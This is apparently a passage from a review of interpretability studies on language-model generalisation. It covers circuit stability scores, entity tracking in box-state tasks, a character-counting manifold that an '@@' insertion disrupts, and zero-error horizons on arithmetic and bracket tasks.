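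Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, included the MLPs and turned the idea into a score. For each type of problem $s$, every connection $e$ in the network gets an importance

$$c_s(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_s}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big],$$

where $L$ measures performance, $M$ is the model and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that connection ablated. The similarity $K$ of two circuits is the rank correlation between their lists of importances. It is 1 if both types of problem rank all the connections in the same order.

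A set of types is one way of partitioning the task, and a researcher may consider several partitions $\mathcal S$. The model is circuit stable at level $\varepsilon$ if, for the partition with the lowest score,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim\mathcal S}\,[K(c_s,c_{s'})]>\varepsilon.$$

The argument for this measure is that a model that uses a different method for every input length would eventually run out of capacity, while one that reuses a method might not.

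Gemma-2-2b has over 79,000 connections. With a similarity threshold of 0.6, the 64 types of sum fell into roughly five families. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number. Accuracy also depended on the order of the numbers. The model got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one and 47% when the order was reversed. Accuracy didn't always fall with length, since the model got 22% right when adding two eight-digit numbers but only 3% when the second number had six digits.

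This does not show that unstable circuits cause the errors. When a model is almost always wrong, its importance scores may become noisy, which would lower the correlations even if the model's method stayed the same. The number of families also depends on the cutoff, since all 64 types form a single family at a threshold of 0.4. Two circuits with different parts may also carry out the same algorithm, as Quirke and colleagues found in their small adders. Sun accepts this but argues that a model with duplicate mechanisms should still generalise less well.

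Stability is not always desirable. Sun tested phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on logical expressions. Parentheses don't change the answer in expressions that contain only "not", but the model used different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. In expressions with "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should treat expressions with and without them differently. Researchers who use the score must therefore decide in advance which inputs a single method should cover.

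In another test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had more stable circuits when Sun prompted them to reason in writing about sports. But the types in that test were random subsets of the same questions, so the score measured how much the circuits varied from sample to sample.

The score also weights types by how often they occur, which is a more serious problem for robustness. Suppose we divide sums by whether they contain a long carry of the kind that the invented adder drops, as 0.315% of them do. Even if a model used unrelated circuits for the two types, with a similarity of zero, a random pair of sums would contain one of each only 0.6% of the time, so the score would be 0.994. The 2024 definition used the largest difference between any two types, so it would have revealed the difference in circuits.

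### Objects that disappear from every box

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out a mechanism and then used it to predict errors. In each problem, a model reads a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and must say what one box contains. They studied CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B without training them on the task.

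The models do not keep a running record of what is in each box, and CodeLlama seems to gather the relevant information only after the question specifies a box. At the last token of the question, probes on CodeLlama predicted whether a mentioned object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance was about 50%. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, where chance was about 12%.

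An instruction to remove an object made CodeLlama less likely to name that object relative to others, even when the question was about a different box. Tang and colleagues suspected that the model marks the object as removed without recording which box it came from. Probes could detect the removal at both the object's name and the box number, and did so more accurately at the number. But erasing this information at the number had no effect on the answer, while erasing it at the name often restored the object to the answer.

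The usual test problems cannot reveal this fault because each object is in only one box, so removing it from every box gives the same answer as removing it from the right one. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 problems for each of three situations in which the answers would differ. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object and, in those cases, how often erasing the removal mark at the best layer brought it back.

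| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Brought back (13B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction names a box that does not contain the object | 84% | 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and one is removed | 56% | 27% | 73% / 74% |
| The object is removed and later put into another box | 62% | 1% | 24% / 50% |

Some of these omissions may have other causes, because CodeLlama often lists only some of a box's contents even when nothing has been removed. The interventions are better evidence that the mark caused most of the errors in the first two situations. In the third, the prediction failed for the larger model, and that model's 50% in the last column is based on only about three errors. The mechanism was a good guide to which problems to try, but the size of the fault still had to be measured in each model.

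### A counting illusion

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in a similar way. When the model continues text with a fixed line width, it has to predict where each line ends. Tokens vary in length, so the model must count the characters already in the line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

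Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations at each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a curve mostly contained in a six-dimensional subspace. Attention heads compare the position on this curve with the position on a similar curve for line width, and respond strongly when only a few characters remain in the line. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six-dimensional subspace strongly affected predictions of line breaks but had little effect on predictions of other tokens.

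Some of the heads involved attend from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in listings of code changes, these heads also attend to "@@", after which a new line count may begin. This suggested that "@@" would also disturb the count in ordinary prose.

The test prompt was a passage about chemical elements in which the word "aluminum" would not fit on the line. The model originally gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Inserting "@@" without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. As a control, the researchers tried 180 different two-character insertions in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the most likely continuation. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Insertions that drew more attention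 away from the previous line break also tended to change the prediction more.

This supports the proposed cause, because a general sensitivity to odd characters would not be limited to code symbols. The insertion also caused errors when the model had to compare two lengths explicitly. But the control experiment used a single prompt, so it does not show how often such errors occur in ordinary documents.

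T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, although the layers where the count was easiest to read came later than in Claude. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of line breaks, while GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% despite being larger, a gap T-Tech attributes mainly to training data. The study used probes without interventions, so it does not show whether these models use the curve or whether they are susceptible to the illusion.

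Without studying the model, someone who thought carefully about the box task might have tried two identical objects, but hardly anyone would have guessed that "@@" could affect line breaks in a passage about chemistry.

### Exact tasks with and without written reasoning

In January 2026, Sato tested GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, requiring it to answer immediately and without tools. Sato measured the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model solves every problem correctly.

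| Task | Horizon | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, by larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82: answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 |
| Parity, by length of bit string | 4 | 11000: answered odd |
| Bracket matching, by length of string | 10 | A string of 11 brackets: answered balanced |
| Fewest colours for a graph, by number of nodes | 4 | A graph that needs two colours: answered three |

On multiplication, GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. Its failure on brackets is more surprising, because a string with an odd number of brackets can never balance.

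The horizon covers every input up to a certain size, so it cannot miss a rare failure in that range, as a random sample can. Two Qwen2.5 models both had 98.6% accuracy on products up to 99 × 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42. However, a single error determines the horizon, and the wording of the prompt can change it. One model with 14 billion parameters had horizons from 26 to 43 across five prompts. The horizon also does not measure how common errors are beyond it.

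On 22 January 2026, Sato found that the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering still often got a similar bracket string wrong in its web interface. This was an informal check without an error rate. All these results come from a December 2025 model version, and later models may do better.

An older model's accuracy at state tracking similarly declines as problems get larger. After two worked examples, and without writing out its reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B listed a box's contents exactly in 91% of Tang and colleagues' problems where one instruction affected that box, and in 57% of those where seven did.

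Writing out intermediate steps changes what a transformer has to compute internally. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to write down every state of an automaton with 60 states and 60 possible inputs, so each step depends only on which of 3,600 state-input pairs is present. They could match 90% of the neurons in the last layer's MLP to a particular next state, with each neuron responding to the pairs that lead to that state.

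Neurons of this kind resemble heuristics, but together they can cover the whole transition table, which the model can apply again at every step. Addition could work the same way. One column with a possible incoming carry has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, so a model that writes out each column could add long numbers using rules that are reliable on those 200 cases. Zhang and colleagues' models also handled sequences that mixed inputs they had seen only in separate sequences during training, whereas an LSTM did not. This is evidence that the models use the written states, but they were trained on this task alone.

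Giving a model a calculator takes the arithmetic out of the network. Sato points out that such a system could have an unlimited horizon for multiplication but can still fail by not calling the calculator or by misusing its result. A tester therefore has to say whether a claim concerns the network's answer in one pass, its written procedure, or the whole system with tools.

### What carries over from small models

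Larger models can also have high accuracy and still fail on simple inputs. Liu and colleagues found such failures in older language models on the flip-flop task, and Sato found them in a leading model of early 2026. Tang and colleagues confirmed in a 13-billion-parameter model that a probe can read information from a place where the model does not use it. The circles from modular addition also appear in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

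Knowing a large model's mechanism has also helped researchers predict its failures on whole classes of input and, in Huang, Tao and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in individual answers. Researchers have shown this for only a few tasks, and they had to work out the mechanism for each one.

Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models on permutations and found that the models combined more and more steps from layer to layer. Tang and colleagues looked for a similar progression in two larger models, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, on a more natural task and found none. They suspect that the difference is due to the task, because their instructions name the objects to be moved and the model can look them up.

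None of these studies trained a large model repeatedly with different seeds, so they cannot show whether another run would produce the same removal mark or the same heuristics. None proved a bound on a large model's accuracy. The detailed studies of addition used numbers that fit into one token, and the studies of longer numbers grouped sums by length, not by carries. It is therefore unknown whether the mechanisms in pretrained models would still work on a stress set of long carry chains.
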